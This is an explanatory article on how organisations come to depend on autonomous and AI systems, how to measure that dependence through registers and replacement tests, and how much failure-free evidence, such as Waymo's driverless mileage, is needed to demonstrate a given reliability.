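# Depending Safely on Autonomous Systems: How Fast to Deploy Them and How to Prevent Over-Reliance

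## What it means to depend on an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars and software that blocks suspicious card payments before anyone at the bank has looked at them. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of an international workshop for computer scientists, also mentions space exploration, the dismantling of nuclear plants and robots that help people at home. Simple machines such as thermostats have long acted by themselves, but for most of their history autonomous machines did narrow jobs under fixed rules. Systems that learn patterns from data now take on work that used to need a trained person, such as deciding who gets credit or answering a customer's complaint.

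Organisations that run critical services must decide how fast to hand work over to autonomous systems and what to do when those systems fail. Both decisions depend on how the organisation relies on the systems, but people use the word "dependence" for several different situations.

### Use, reliance, dependence and over-reliance

A bank might put an AI assistant on its customer helpline. At first the assistant answers some of the calls, while a full staff answers the rest and checks what the assistant tells people. At this stage the bank uses the assistant but doesn't rely on it. The bank begins to rely on it when the staff accept its answers without checking them. Reliance is a behavior, so it can differ from trust, which is a state of mind. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a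 system to save time or reduce their workload. A clerk may distrust the assistant but still pass on its answers because forty callers are waiting.

A service depends on an autonomous system when it could not continue acceptably if the system went away. For example, a bank that uses an assistant to answer calls becomes dependent once it has let so many staff go that callers would wait for days without the assistant. The bank's staffing has changed, but the assistant may work no better or worse than it did on its first day. Nobody can therefore find out how dependent a service is by examining the software alone.

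Over-reliance means trusting or needing a system more than its demonstrated reliability and the available fallback justify. The bank over-relies if it cuts its staff because of one good month. Much of the research uses a narrower meaning. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a case that fits this narrower meaning, in which lawyers filed a court brief containing six precedents made up by a language model (a program trained on text to produce more text).

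Experimenters can count the cases that meet the narrow definition, but it leaves out the bank, where every answer so far may have been right. Ibrahim and colleagues use a separate word, overdependence, for the habit of substituting a machine's processes for one's own judgement and learning, and they note that it can arise without any single error of reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* similarly warns that people who accept everything from a very accurate system will get good results, but are merely complying and may be unable to tell the rare bad recommendation from the rest.

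Dependence also comes in degrees. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper on AI in regulated financial firms, sorts AI components by what would happen if the firm lost them. A component is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or supplier with acceptable effort and delay. It is degradable if the service could fall back to a reduced or non-AI version, as a helpline can while the company keeps a staffed contact centre. It is irreducible if the service would fail without it. Shelby's example is a machine-learning model that monitors payments at a firm that has already scrapped the rule-based program it replaced.

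Someone has to define "acceptably" to determine whether a degradable service counts as dependent. UK financial regulators require firms to decide this in advance by setting an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the most disruption to it that the firm could tolerate. Firms must also show that they can stay within that limit under severe but plausible conditions.

### When dependence is safe

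Depending on a machine can be reasonable. Most people who work on the thirtieth floor depend on a lift, and they are right not to worry about it. *Deaths and injuries involving elevators or escalators* (2006) gives an old estimate that lifts and escalators together killed about 30 people a year in the United States. Lifts caused almost 90% of those deaths, and 14 of the dead each year were people working on or near lifts. To turn deaths into a rate, we need the exposure, meaning the amount of use over which a system could fail. Schirn (2024), in *ASME A17.4-2015*, gives an industry figure of about 20.6 billion lift rides a year. Together, these figures imply roughly one death per 1.5 billion rides among people who were not there to work on the lift, though the rate is imprecise because the death and ride figures are nearly two decades apart.

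A record like that, of reliability over extensive use, is the plainest of the conditions that seem to make dependence safe, but it covers only the circumstances that have come up so far. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that statistics can represent, which designers typically build autonomous AI to handle, from the cascades and surprises that critical infrastructure also has to survive. AI failures can also be harder to notice. A stuck lift is obviously stuck, but a model that scores loan applications can keep returning scores on time and in the right format while they get steadily worse because the bank has started lending to a new kind of customer. Shelby calls this silent degradation, and monitoring that checks only whether the service responds will not detect it.

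Another condition is a working fallback, meaning the people, equipment or simpler system that takes over when the autonomous system stops or someone stops it. The stairs are a fallback for the lift, and a hospital's diesel generator is a fallback for the electric grid. Fallbacks are documented more often than they are actually available. For a human fallback, Shelby checks whether it has staff, whether they could still do the work without the AI, and whether they practise often enough to stay able to. Shelby counts the component as irreducible, "whatever the register claims", if the firm has let the old process deteriorate.

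Whether failures stay separate also matters. When one lift sticks, the lift next door keeps running, and an engineer can attend to the stuck one. In a correlated failure, many systems fail together because they share a model, supplier, update or situation they cannot handle, as when a power cut stops every lift in a district. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes such a shared weakness from a cascade, in which disruption spreads from one service to another, and warns that simultaneous failures do not by themselves prove a cascade. Correlated failure is a concern with AI because many firms build on the same few models, and no single firm can see how many others would fail alongside it.

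Another condition is reversibility, the ability to go back to an earlier way of working if the new one disappoints. Lifts and electricity do badly on this, since nobody can run a forty-storey tower on stairs and no modern city could go without power. People live with this because failures are rare and mostly short and local. So a weakness in one of the four conditions can, it seems, be offset to some extent by strength in the others. This is an interpretation of familiar cases that no experiment has established, and how much one condition can make up for another is an open question for any new technology.

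Depending on pocket calculators seems worth the loss of some speed at mental arithmetic. Ibrahim and colleagues consider this loss less concerning than the loss of other skills, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and errors usually do little harm. They think language models are different, because the models were not yet reliably correct across the range of things people ask of them, and because the abilities at stake, such as critical reasoning and writing, support many others. Models have improved a good deal since 2025, which weakens the argument about reliability. Losing those abilities is still as much of a concern, because someone who has lost the habit of critical reasoning is also less able to notice when the tool is wrong.

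Shelby therefore makes a larger claim: a system can be accurate, fair, well documented and properly supervised, and still be dangerous to depend on if a firm has only one supplier for it and no rehearsed way to carry on without it. Shelby constructed the paper's examples as illustrations and doesn't count how many firms are in that position, but the logical point doesn't require a count.

### Why speed is a separate question

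Even when a system is very reliable, deploying it quickly can increase the harm it does before its makers can correct a fault. Suppose a program makes a harmful mistake once in every million uses, and its makers need thirty days after the first case to find and correct the cause. At ten thousand uses a day, the first case appears after about a hundred days, and the makers should expect 0.3 further cases before the correction. At ten million uses a day, the first case appears within hours, and about 300 more follow. The harm before correction is the failure rate multiplied by the daily use and by the delay, and fast deployment increases daily use without shortening the delay.

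Even in this example, fast deployment exposes the fault three months sooner and brings any benefits of the system to more people earlier. The case for slower deployment therefore has to rest on the things that cannot keep up with a fast one.

It takes millions of uses to measure a failure that happens once in a million, and testing before deployment cannot yet supply that evidence. Farrell and colleagues write that the assurance of autonomous systems, which means showing that they will behave as they should, "remains unresolved". Their workshop met in June 2024 and their report is dated 25 June 2026, which gives some idea of the field's pace.

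People lose skills faster than they can rebuild them. Deskilling is the loss of a human ability because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. It can happen without anyone choosing it, and a company that has lost its experienced staff needs months or years to train new ones. Attention also fades. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other available information contradicts it, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. A long run of correct outputs tends to strengthen this bias, so the people who are supposed to catch errors may be least watchful when the system's record looks best. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in 1983.

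Backup arrangements decay in much the same way. In Shelby's helpline example, the temptation to shrink the contact centre because the assistant is doing well is a greater danger than the assistant failing. No single cut looks like a decision to depend on the software. Reversing the cuts requires premises, money and people, while the assistant may need little more than extra computing power to take another million calls.

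Law is the slowest of all to change when it has to be written from scratch. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its most demanding duties, which cover high-risk systems, were due in August 2026 and August 2027. A provisional political agreement in May 2026 postponed the main ones to December 2027 and August 2028. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has declined to write AI-specific rules because it considers detailed rules a poor fit for a technology that changes over months. But older law can already apply to AI. The UK rules on keeping important financial services running make no exception for it, and firms have had to comply with them in full since 2025.

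### How many people and firms use AI in 2026

Those timetables contrast with the uptake of Muse, a consumer product that Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched on 8 September 2026. Muse is a personal agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, and its most common use is shopping. More than 10 million people had started using it by Meta's third-quarter earnings call about six weeks later, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, although it was available only in the United States and Canada. Asianet Newsable's *Meta's Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that around a quarter of users engaged with it daily and that Meta was building capacity for more than a billion people. These figures come from a chief executive addressing investors. Trying a shopping agent is also different from needing one, since most of these users could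 presumably go back to ordering things for themselves immediately.

The broadest measure of AI use by American businesses is a Census Bureau survey. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the results published at the start of December 2026, in which 25.0% of US establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months. Among computing and publishing firms, the share using it is above 60%. The overall share has grown over the year, since the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put it between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. These figures can't be compared with those from earlier years because in November 2025 the Bureau widened its question from AI in producing goods or services to AI "in any business function" during the past two weeks, so a firm where somebody drafted an email with a chatbot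 now counts as a user.

Workers report a similar spread. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker, 16% of US employees used AI daily in their jobs in August 2026, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. A year earlier, the daily share was 10%, Kemp reported in *AI Use at Work Rises*.

None of these surveys measures dependence, but their findings on depth of use suggest that much of the use is shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a supplement to the Census Bureau survey, found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer of the fifteen business functions the supplement covers. Gallup found in May 2026 that only 14% of employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users mainly save time on searching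 and writing, and that most report no change in mental effort.

A Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses comes closer to measuring dependence. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of the 2,473 owners surveyed used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. All the owners had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, which may help explain why their rate of use is more than three times the Census Bureau's. Even a firm that has fully integrated AI does not depend on it if the firm could manage without it for a week or two.

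The surveys also don't cover how much of this AI acts by itself. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked UK financial firms about this in an older survey, published in November 2024 and cited by Shelby. Most uses involved some degree of autonomous decision-making, but only a small fraction were fully autonomous.

Adoption figures can understate dependence as well as overstate it. A shop that truthfully tells the Census Bureau it uses no AI may still be unable to take card payments when its bank's fraud-detection model breaks down. Shelby argues that firms often do not know about the AI components in their own services, because AI tends to arrive inside a supplier's product or through a team that adds it to a workflow without recording it in the firm's register.

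## Finding out how dependent a service already is

Dependence on a system is dangerous when the replacement time is longer than the tolerable absence. The replacement time is how long a fallback or another supplier needs to bring the service back to an acceptable level. The tolerable absence is how long the service can go without the system before the harm becomes unacceptable. A hospital can go a fortnight without the program that drafts its newsletter and nobody is hurt, but someone could die if it went that long without the program that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations.

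### The procedure

An organisation starts by listing the functions the system performs. It then finds out who supplies each function, estimates how long the service could tolerate losing it, and tests how long replacement takes. The list should name functions rather than products, because one product often does several jobs and only some of them are urgent. A government doing this for a whole country can start from the official US list of 55 national critical functions, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* points to.

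The search for suppliers has to include the suppliers' own suppliers. A company that sells dispatch software may rent its language model from a second company, which runs the model in a third company's data centre. Shelby recommends reviewing the finished register by supplier as well as by service. In one example, a financial firm uses the same company's model for its helpline, for several internal tools and for checking new customers' documents. Perhaps none of these uses is critical by itself, but the firm would lose all of them at once if the model became unavailable.

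People who know what happens to those kept waiting should estimate the tolerable absence, because that means judging harm. They should write down their estimate before the replacement test, because a manager who already knows that replacement takes six hours will be tempted to decide that six hours is tolerable.

A system can also keep running while its answers go wrong. Shelby therefore wants firms to set a tolerance for wrong answers too, an error level at which they treat the model as failed and switch to the fallback. The harm starts when the answers go bad, possibly long before anyone notices, so the organisation has to add the detection time to the replacement time. If a firm audits a model once a month, the model can be wrong for most of a month before anyone begins to replace it. Shelby concedes that monitoring is much harder when the model belongs to a supplier who may change it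 without notice.

Lee (2026) reports in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, against 42 days across the industry. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells monitoring for industrial control systems. Organisations that pay for good monitoring probably do other things well too, so monitoring may not explain the whole gap. Even five days is longer than many critical services could tolerate.

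The replacement test requires the organisation to take the system away, at first in a simulation, and time how long people or other software take to do the work to an acceptable standard. A firm with hundreds of AI components can't test them all at once. Shelby grades each component by how critical it is and how easily the firm could do without it, and puts the most effort into critical components with no fallback. These grades are qualitative, and the paper leaves a score for the time and effort of substitution to future work. Timing the replacement supplies part of that score.

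The comparison leaves out how likely the system is to fail. A service that fails the test, as a tower block with lifts would, is protected only by the system's reliability and the speed of repairs.

### An emergency dispatch service

Suppose an emergency dispatch service uses an AI system to answer 1,000 calls a day, judge how urgent they are and send ambulances. Human dispatchers used to handle 25 calls each per day, so the service would need 40 of them at work to replace the system (1,000 ÷ 25). Most have left since the system arrived, and the 12 trained dispatchers who remain have other jobs in the control room. In an outage, they could handle 300 calls a day (12 × 25), or 30% of the total.

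The service's register might look like this, with all the figures invented:

| Function | Supplier | Tolerable absence | Replacement time in a drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering calls, judging urgency, sending ambulances | Software company, using another company's language model | 5 minutes | 3 minutes for 30% of calls, 6 months for the rest |
| Writing up a record of each call | The same software company | 3 days | 1 day, from ambulance crews' notes |
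| Forecasting next month's demand | Data contractor | 1 month | 1 week, with a spreadsheet |

The service would need the six months to hire and train 28 more dispatchers. Only the first function is dangerous to lose, although the same software company supplies both. A record saying only that the service "uses AI for dispatch, with human backup" would have been true but nearly useless, because it wouldn't show which function is dangerous to lose or how long hiring and training would take.

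Even 30% is a generous estimate, because it assumes that all 12 dispatchers work every day. If each takes two days off a week, they would cover about 21% of calls on average. They also might not reach the most urgent callers, because the system that ranks calls by urgency has failed.

The service could shorten the replacement time by keeping more dispatchers' skills current. It could also arrange for a neighbouring service to take its overflow, if that service has spare staff and does not use the same system.

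### How the answers go wrong

The register is only as accurate as the information people enter, and suppliers are easy to miss. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, covers the fourth survey of AI in UK finance, which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in October 2026. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms described and 53% of the most important ones. While 77% of respondents relied on deep technical understanding for systems built in-house, only 24% did so for systems they had bought. The three largest companies that rent out access to models accounted for 54% of such supplier relationships, so two products with different names may well run on the same company's models.

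Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for their most important bought-in systems. A contract may entitle a firm to compensation after an outage, but it doesn't provide staff to answer customers' calls during one. The detailed findings come from 105 full responses, and Legal 500 cautions that they describe those firms, not the whole sector.

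A register can also go out of date without the firm changing anything. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion among members of how little control firms may have over suppliers' updates, which often arrive at short notice. The consortium is working with an industry taskforce on ways to make the components and services behind AI systems easier to see. Until that work succeeds, a firm has to keep asking its suppliers what they use and repeat its tests after major updates.

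Informal use is harder to find, because there may be no supplier to ask and no contract to read. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) covers a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by the research firm FT Longitude with SAS and Microsoft, both of which sell software to banks. Of those surveyed, 92% said their institution had at least one large language model developed or operating outside its formal governance. This is a loose measure, since one forgotten experiment in a large bank would count, and it doesn't show that any service needs those models, but it suggests that a register compiled only from approved systems will be incomplete almost everywhere.

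In the dispatch service, the 12 dispatchers might use a translation app on their own phones for callers who speak little English. Nobody would have listed the app, because the service didn't buy it. If it runs on the same language model as the dispatch system, an outage of that model would stop both. If losing the app slowed the dispatchers to 20 calls a day each, they would cover 24% of calls instead of 30%. Managers are more likely to hear about such tools if they promise not to punish the people who use them.

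A register can also list backups that wouldn't be available when needed. The dispatch service's emergency plan may still list 40 dispatchers because nobody removed the ones who left. The same 12 people may also be listed in a second plan as the backup for the non-emergency line, and they can't do both jobs on the same day. In the UK survey, firms described many of their cloud suppliers as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but Lewis Silkin notes that only a minority had tested their plans for leaving. IT-Online reports that 42% of the banks in its survey had no defined "kill switch" for AI models that cross preset limits. A bank with no agreed way to turn a model off will struggle even to begin a replacement test.

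The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* describes a similar problem in public institutions, whose safeguards rely on steady staffing, working infrastructure and functioning administration. These are often the first things to weaken in a crisis, so a drill held in normal conditions can overstate how well a backup will work.

Some of these mistakes come from how firms divide the work. Shelby notes that the people who check AI models for accuracy and fairness rarely share a register with those who keep services running. Larger budgets don't necessarily solve this. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, summarises five reviews of US infrastructure sectors, which all found that AI adoption was outpacing governance. One sector described a well-funded programme with review boards and a single platform for deploying AI, but adoption was outpacing governance there too.

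The FCA now expects firms to stress-test their AI systems, keep fallback options and understand any reliance on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Switching the system off in a realistic test shows staff which other tools stop with it and who is actually there to take over, so the test can correct the register as well as time the backup.

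### Measuring dependence across a country

Governments know less about this dependence than individual firms do. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK's AI Security Institute to monitor how AI affects the resilience of essential services. RAND Europe says there is limited information on where operators use AI, how dependent they are becoming, and whether they could recover from a failure. This is partly because the evidence is scattered across sectors and the usual measures of performance and compliance do not capture the new weaknesses well, according to RAND Europe. It adds that reliance on one supplier or the loss of staff skills can build up gradually, unnoticed until something breaks.

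The framework separates the extent of AI exposure (here, how far AI has spread through a sector, not the amount of use over which it could fail), the sources of fragility, and the maturity of the measures for managing them. The distinction matters because two water companies could use the same AI to schedule their pumps, and so have equal exposure, while only one still employs engineers who can schedule them by hand. The degree of autonomy is a poor substitute for any of the three. In the UK finance survey, 80% of full respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Most of the agents supported decisions that people made and carried out, but a firm can still depend on an agent's recommendations if its staff no longer know how to decide without them.

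RAND Europe is studying energy and water in detail, with further analysis of food and telecommunications. It is using surveys, interviews, scenario exercises and workshops with operators and regulators. The framework is still in development, so it has no track record of identifying a dangerous dependence before an outage. Its usefulness will depend largely on whether operators report tested replacement times or only describe their plans, because a survey of plans would count the dispatch service's 40 dispatchers.

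The trade association techUK also wants a national map. Its paper *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* lists four priorities for government, the first of which is to find out where operators use AI and who is responsible for it. A RAND Europe researcher helped to shape the paper's themes, so its support is not wholly independent. techUK also observes that most infrastructure operators buy their AI, which makes the purchase a useful time to ask for evidence. Buyers have more power to demand a list of a supplier's own suppliers before they sign than after their service depends on the product.

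*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, raises the same concern about timing. It argues that American infrastructure is coming to rely on AI for its core operations before operators understand the risks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities gradually began connecting their systems to the internet, and notes that they have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues think the stakes are higher this time because a failure in a water utility's control system may leave the pipes dry, which is more serious than the needless fraud alert a customer may get when a bank's model fails.

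The history supports their point about how long the consequences of such a decision can last. Lee describes an attack on Poland's energy network in December 2025 by a group that had already attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016. The attack came about three decades after the first utilities went online, and its targets included systems for managing renewable energy. But the comparison is a weaker guide to what will go wrong, because connecting to the internet mainly let attackers in, whereas an AI system can fail without an attacker. Utilities also gained a good deal from being online, so the lesson is that they should have built in protection while they were connecting, not that they should have stayed offline.

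Pendleton and colleagues recommend acting now to make AI in infrastructure more resilient, before reversing course becomes too difficult or costly. They draw their measures from established practice in making new technologies safer to adopt, and address them to federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in, and they believe precautions are affordable during the current investment boom. Some operators will dispute that last claim. The argument for acting early is easier to defend, because the dispatch service could have kept its 28 missing dispatchers by continuing to pay them, but now needs six months to replace them.

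They also point out that infrastructure and AI depend on each other, since AI requires data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A replacement test should therefore include the conditions likely to cause the outage. If a storm cuts the power to the dispatch system's data centre and also doubles the number of emergency calls to 2,000, the same 12 dispatchers can handle only 15% of them.

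## Setting the reliability required and the evidence that would show it

The emergency dispatch service in the earlier example can go five minutes without its AI system but would need six months to replace it fully. Its callers' safety therefore depends on how rarely the system fails. Before the service lets any more dispatchers go, it has to decide what failure rate is acceptable and then find out whether the system meets it. The second step is usually harder, and for a strict requirement it can take longer than the software stays in use.

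The service needs one limit for outages and another for wrong answers. A system that runs 99.9% of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year. Wrong answers are harder to notice than outages, so evidence about them takes more work to collect.

### Average driver, careful driver or much safer

Most debate about standards concerns driverless cars, because there is a long record of human driving to compare them with. The usual minimum is the safety of the average human driver. If a car crashes no more often than the drivers it replaces, using it makes the roads no more dangerous, and later improvements make them safer. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), from the US research institute RAND, suggests that allowing cars on the road before they reach that level might help them reach it sooner and save more lives overall, although one bad crash could also turn the public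 against the whole industry.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complains that Americans already ask too much of machines, expecting them to be flawless while tolerating the deaths that human drivers cause. He makes this complaint in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a response to a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

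The average, however, includes drunk drivers. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) cites figures showing that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal US crashes. A car that only matched the average could be less safe for a passenger who would otherwise have driven sober, which is the argument for using a careful driver as the standard. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, compares its cars' ability to avoid collisions with that of a model driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. It can't turn this comparison into a crash rate per mile, because nobody knows how many miles people drive unimpaired and attentive.

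The US aviation regulator sets a much stricter target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. One argument for such strictness is that a software fault can affect every similar call until somebody corrects it, while a tired dispatcher makes mistakes on one shift. The argument against it is delay. A limit ten times as strict takes about ten times as much evidence to check, and people keep dying in ordinary crashes while a developer perfects its cars.

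The choice should probably depend on the fallback. A system that matches an average dispatcher may be worth using while 40 dispatchers are still there to correct it and take over. It should be much better before they leave, because its errors will then reach callers directly and the service will need months to undo the decision. Suppose the service sets a limit of fewer than 1 grave error in 100,000 calls, meaning one that delays help to someone in danger of dying. At 1,000 calls a day, that limit allows three or four such errors a year.

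### Why average accuracy is not reliability

Suppliers like to advertise accuracy, the share of tasks a system gets right. Imagine two programs that each handle 80% of a bank's refund requests correctly. One always succeeds with eight kinds of request and always fails with two others, so the bank can send those two kinds to its staff. The other succeeds 80% of the time with every kind, and the bank can't tell which request it will get wrong next.

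Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure differences like this one. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, they divide reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the system can predict its failures) and safety (how bad the failures are). They measure consistency by running each task several times, computing (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging the results over all tasks. A program scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The bank's predictable program would score 1 and its erratic one 0.36.

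Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service cases. Each model tried each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made the models' tools fail a fifth of the time and asked the models how confident they were.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those two years. Reliability improved moderately on the airline cases and hardly at all on the general tasks. Most models performed well when a tool broke, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. The newest models gave more realistic confidence ratings, but on the general tasks they became no better at telling their successes from their failures. They also broke the airline's rules less often than older models. Wrong charges and refunds were the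 most common violation.

However, a program that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score of 1, and if it improves until it succeeds half the time, its score drops to 0. Some of the flat trend may therefore come from models starting to succeed at tasks they used to fail. The study also uses only two sets of tasks and doesn't cover models released since mid-2026.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, and still be unacceptable on its own. This distinction between assisted and autonomous use matters more as people supervise agents less.

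An agent that rarely fails on a single step can still fail on most long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, gives the example of an agent that gets 95% of steps right on a 20-step task. Since 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36, it completes little more than a third of such tasks without an error. To complete 95% of them without an error, it would have to get about 99.7% of steps right.

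This formula may underestimate how many tasks an agent completes, though Alenezi treats it as an upper bound because errors often come together and one can lead to another. When errors bunch together, more tasks are free of them. An agent that fails every step of 5% of its tasks and no step of the rest gets 95% of its steps right and completes 95% of its tasks. An agent that repairs its own mistakes will also do better than the formula. Because a per-step figure may be a poor guide in either direction, the dispatch service should count failures per call, from the first ring to the ambulance's arrival.

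### What a clean record proves

Suppose each call goes gravely wrong with probability e, independently of the other calls. The chance that one call goes well is 1 − e, and the chance that N calls in a row go well is (1 − e)^N. A system that fails often is unlikely to produce a long clean run. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

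(1 − e)^N = 0.05

The solution is e = 1 − 0.05^(1/N). For large N this is close to 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3.

With ten clean calls, the bound is 25.9%, so a system that handles ten emergencies perfectly in a sales demonstration could still mishandle a quarter of emergencies. To show fewer than 1 grave error in 100,000 calls, the service needs about 300,000 clean calls. The system would answer that many in 300 days at full scale. If it took only 5% of calls, it would need more than 16 years, so a trial kept small for safety can't provide this evidence in a practical amount of time.

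| Limit to demonstrate | Clean calls needed | Time at 1,000 calls a day | Time at 50 calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days | 2 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days | 20 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 days | 16 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 8 years | 164 years |

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that this particular system is safe. If a buyer tested twenty systems that each averaged exactly 1 grave error per 100,000 calls, about one would get through 300,000 calls without a grave error by luck.

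Good systems also often fail the test. A system that makes one grave error in 200,000 calls, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through a run that long without one. A system with a tenth of the limit's error rate has a 74% chance. The service could decide in advance to allow one error, but the test would then need about 474,000 calls.

A call also counts as clean only if reviewers would have found any grave error in it. If they miss half of all grave errors, 300,000 apparently clean calls support a limit of only 1 in 50,000.

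### From flight software to driverless taxis

Engineers faced these numbers long before driverless cars. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, asked in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* whether anyone could show that a program would fail less than once in a billion hours. They reasoned that if a program has run for some time without failing, and there is little else to go on, it has roughly an even chance of running for the same time again. Even odds of running a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. They also considered other evidence, such as the quality of the development process and experience with similar software, and concluded that it could not make up for so much missing testing.

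Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This calculation gave a relatively short distance because it assumed no deaths at all. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate a death rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance that the test would detect the improvement. That would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Demonstrating a 20% lower injury rate would take only 161 million miles, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded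 that developers could not prove their cars' safety by test-driving them before release, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever other methods they used.

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance in the easy version. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. At those rates, its cars had about 180 injury crashes over the whole distance, and human drivers would have had about 1,020.

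Waymo made this comparison itself, but its crash counts come from reports that federal rules require it to file, anyone can download the data, and the methods come from peer-reviewed papers. The company still had to choose how to count human crashes. It raises the human figure for injury crashes because American drivers don't report about a third of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be closer to three-quarters. But the finding doesn't depend on the adjustment, because Waymo makes none for crashes in which an airbag went off, and these also fell by 82%.

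IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an outside check covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute's researchers removed duplicate reports and minor scrapes that an ordinary driver would not have reported to the police, which left 64 crashes. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

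The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had to use the mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash. IIHS considers the federal data too weak to monitor a large expansion continuously.

The record is much less informative about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, though that rate includes freeways and country roads and so is only a rough comparison for city streets. Even a record with no deaths would only just show that Waymo's cars are no deadlier than the average driver, and a record with one death would not be enough to show this. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, but it reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 against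 an expected 58. This makes fewer deaths likely as well, but it doesn't rule out a rare fault that kills people without first causing a series of lesser injuries.

The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven relatively few miles. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance.

### What breaks the arithmetic

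The 3/N rule assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same throughout the trial. Software updates break that assumption because some of the recorded calls or miles come from earlier versions. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting them up would leave too few for each release. It also assesses each new version separately before using it. The problem is worse for the dispatch service if its supplier changes the language model every month, because no version then answers more than about 30,000 calls, which is enough to demonstrate a limit of 1 in 10,000 but no lower. The older calls still provide some evidence if there is good reason to think the update did no harm, and statisticians have methods for combining that evidence with data from the new version.

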